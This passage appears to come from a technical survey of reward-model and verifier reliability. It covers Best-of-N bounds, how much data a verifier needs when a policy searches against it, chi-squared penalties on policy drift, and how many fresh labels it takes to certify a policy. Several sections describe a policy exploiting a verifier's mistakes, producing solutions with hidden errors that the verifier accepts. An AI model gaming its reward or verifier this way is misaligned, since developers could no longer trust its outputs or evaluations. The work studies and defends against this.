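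When the true reward is a yes-or-no label, the MSE is the Brier score, so a PAC-Bayes bound on the Brier score also bounds the MSE. Lamb and colleagues' lowest Brier bound on Egida was 0.307. Substituting this value into the formula gives a vacuous result once 1 + χ² exceeds 3.3, which already happens with Best-of-6.

A reward model with no ranking errors can still train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy needs time of at least order v^(−1/3) to gain a fixed amount of reward, where v is the variance of the model's scores across the policy's own outputs. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. A model can rank every pair correctly but give all the likely outputs nearly the same score, and a less accurate model that gives them more varied scores can then train the policy faster. In some of their experiments, a learned reward model produced better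 results than the true reward for this reason. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one policy well may barely train another.

### Verifiers that withstand search

When a verifier rejects a step in a solution, a language model can rewrite that step until the verifier accepts it. The rewritten solutions no longer come from the verifier's training distribution. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (May 2025) compares how much data a verifier needs with and without this kind of search.

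For solutions from a fixed distribution, the answer is modest. If H is the set of possible verifiers and |H| is their number, then

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

labelled solutions are enough for an error of at most ε. An 80-bit update can describe 2⁸⁰ verifiers, so an error of 5% with 95% confidence needs about 1,170 solutions. The theorem assumes that H contains a perfect verifier and that each label gives the position of the first wrong step.

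A trustworthy verifier must meet a higher standard and reject every wrong solution on most new problems, regardless of the solution's source. When each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data contain them all, the same formula applies, with problems in place of solutions. The learner can then treat every one-step departure from the reference solutions as a mistake, but the resulting verifier will also reject any valid solution that the references omit.

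The learner can need vastly more data when a problem has many correct solutions and it is shown one of them at random. The proof divides all possible solutions to a problem into |H| groups and pairs each group with a verifier that rejects it and accepts the rest. One group is wrong, and the learner is not told which. Each correct example shows only that its own group is correct, so the learner needs a number of examples proportional to |H| before it can safely accept even half of the correct solutions. For 2⁸⁰ verifiers, that is more than 10²³ examples.

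This lower bound is a worst case, and some large classes need far fewer examples. If each verifier permits a different subset of n axioms, there are 2ⁿ verifiers, but a number of examples proportional to n is enough. The bound also depends on showing the learner only correct solutions. In the construction above, one labelled wrong solution would identify the bad group. Random sampling from all solutions would find one only about once in |H| attempts, but a model searching for weaknesses might find one much sooner.

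### Fresh labels

The search that exposes a verifier's mistakes can also supply the examples that correct them. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier as a learner that judges solutions one at a time, in any order, while an expert points out the first wrong step. The paper limits the number of false acceptances and counts how many other mistakes the verifier must make.

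In the example with |H| groups, a verifier allowed no false acceptances might wrongly reject |H| − 1 correct solutions before identifying the bad group. If it were allowed one, it could accept everything until its first mistake, which would identify the group. Balcan and colleagues note that allowing one more false acceptance can prevent an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

They also prove that a fixed dataset can be much worse than labels gathered this way. With the same number of examples, training on recorded exchanges between the policy and an expert can raise the rate of false acceptances by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. In their construction, the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the policy responds with a kind of solution that rarely appeared in the recordings and contains a hidden error. These results assume that the class contains a perfect verifier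 and that the expert never misses the first wrong step.

Fresh labels are also the most efficient way to test a system. To prove through Nε that a false acceptance occurs in at most 5% of Best-of-64 runs, developers would need ε below 0.08%, which takes about 3,800 fresh outputs without a single false acceptance. If they run Best-of-64 on new prompts and label only the selected answers, 59 correct answers in a row prove an error of at most 5%. This test avoids the factor N because it samples from the distribution the developers will use. The result holds only for that policy, verifier and N.

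For training, Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data closer to the current policy's outputs, which lowers χ². They do not work out how many labels this would take.

### Limits on drift

Developers can also keep the policy close to the data that the reward model learned from. Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, but a trained policy has no such limit, and the usual penalty on the policy KL does not impose one. Suppose training raises the probability of one output from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 and scales down the rest. The policy KL is only 0.02 nats, but χ² is about a million, and the bound by Tang and colleagues becomes vacuous. The bound is far too pessimistic in this case, because a change affecting 0.1% of outputs can shift the average reward by at most 0.001. But if training did the same to hundreds of such outputs, the harm could be large while the policy KL was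 still only a few nats.

Huang and colleagues penalise χ² directly. Their method gives each output a weight of

max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

where r̂ is its score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the method chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then picks an output at random, with probability proportional to these weights. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.0125, no output can become more than 81 times as likely, however many the developers sample. Once N is large enough, the limit on regret stops depending on N, and with the best β it matches the unavoidable ¼√(C × MSE) up to a constant. That β depends on C and the MSE, which developers usually don't know.

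Sriraman and Block propose a variant for win rate whose guarantee also does not worsen as N grows. They observe that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned Best-of-N mostly either produced better results than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples. Ordinary Best-of-N may be enough for a developer who can test several values of N.

### Repeated certification

Choosing N from test results is a form of selection. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies curves that plot accuracy against N. A developer who picks the best point after seeing the whole curve needs error bars that hold at every N simultaneously. A common shortcut is to resample the recorded answers to each question, but at a nominal confidence of 95%, the resulting error bars missed the exact curve in 58 of 925 runs.

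For 100 questions and every N up to 64, a standard design needs 192,000 generated answers to place the whole curve within about 3 percentage points with valid error bars. In a new study, Sarkar and Baichoo needed only 79,133. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions, and sampling every question in each round removes that part. The standard error bars do not narrow in response, so this change alone does not reduce the number of answers needed. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore also derived error bars that narrow when answers to the same question vary little. The guarantee then covers only those 100 questions, and a claim about new questions would also have to account for the variation between questions.

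Labelling answers as correct or incorrect is a smaller part of the work. Only an answer that scores higher than all the earlier ones can change the selection, so a run of 64 answers needs fewer than five labels on average. The developers may not need many answers per question. Across 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve came within 3 points of its best value by N = 10 answers per question.

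Developers training a policy need a new certificate after each update they intend to deploy. If they plan 20 rounds and want 95% confidence across all of them, they can allow each round a failure probability of 0.25%. Certifying an error of at most 5% then takes 117 correct answers in a row per round instead of 59, for a total of 2,340 labels. After each test, the developers can add its labels to the training data, as long as they draw new prompts for the next test.
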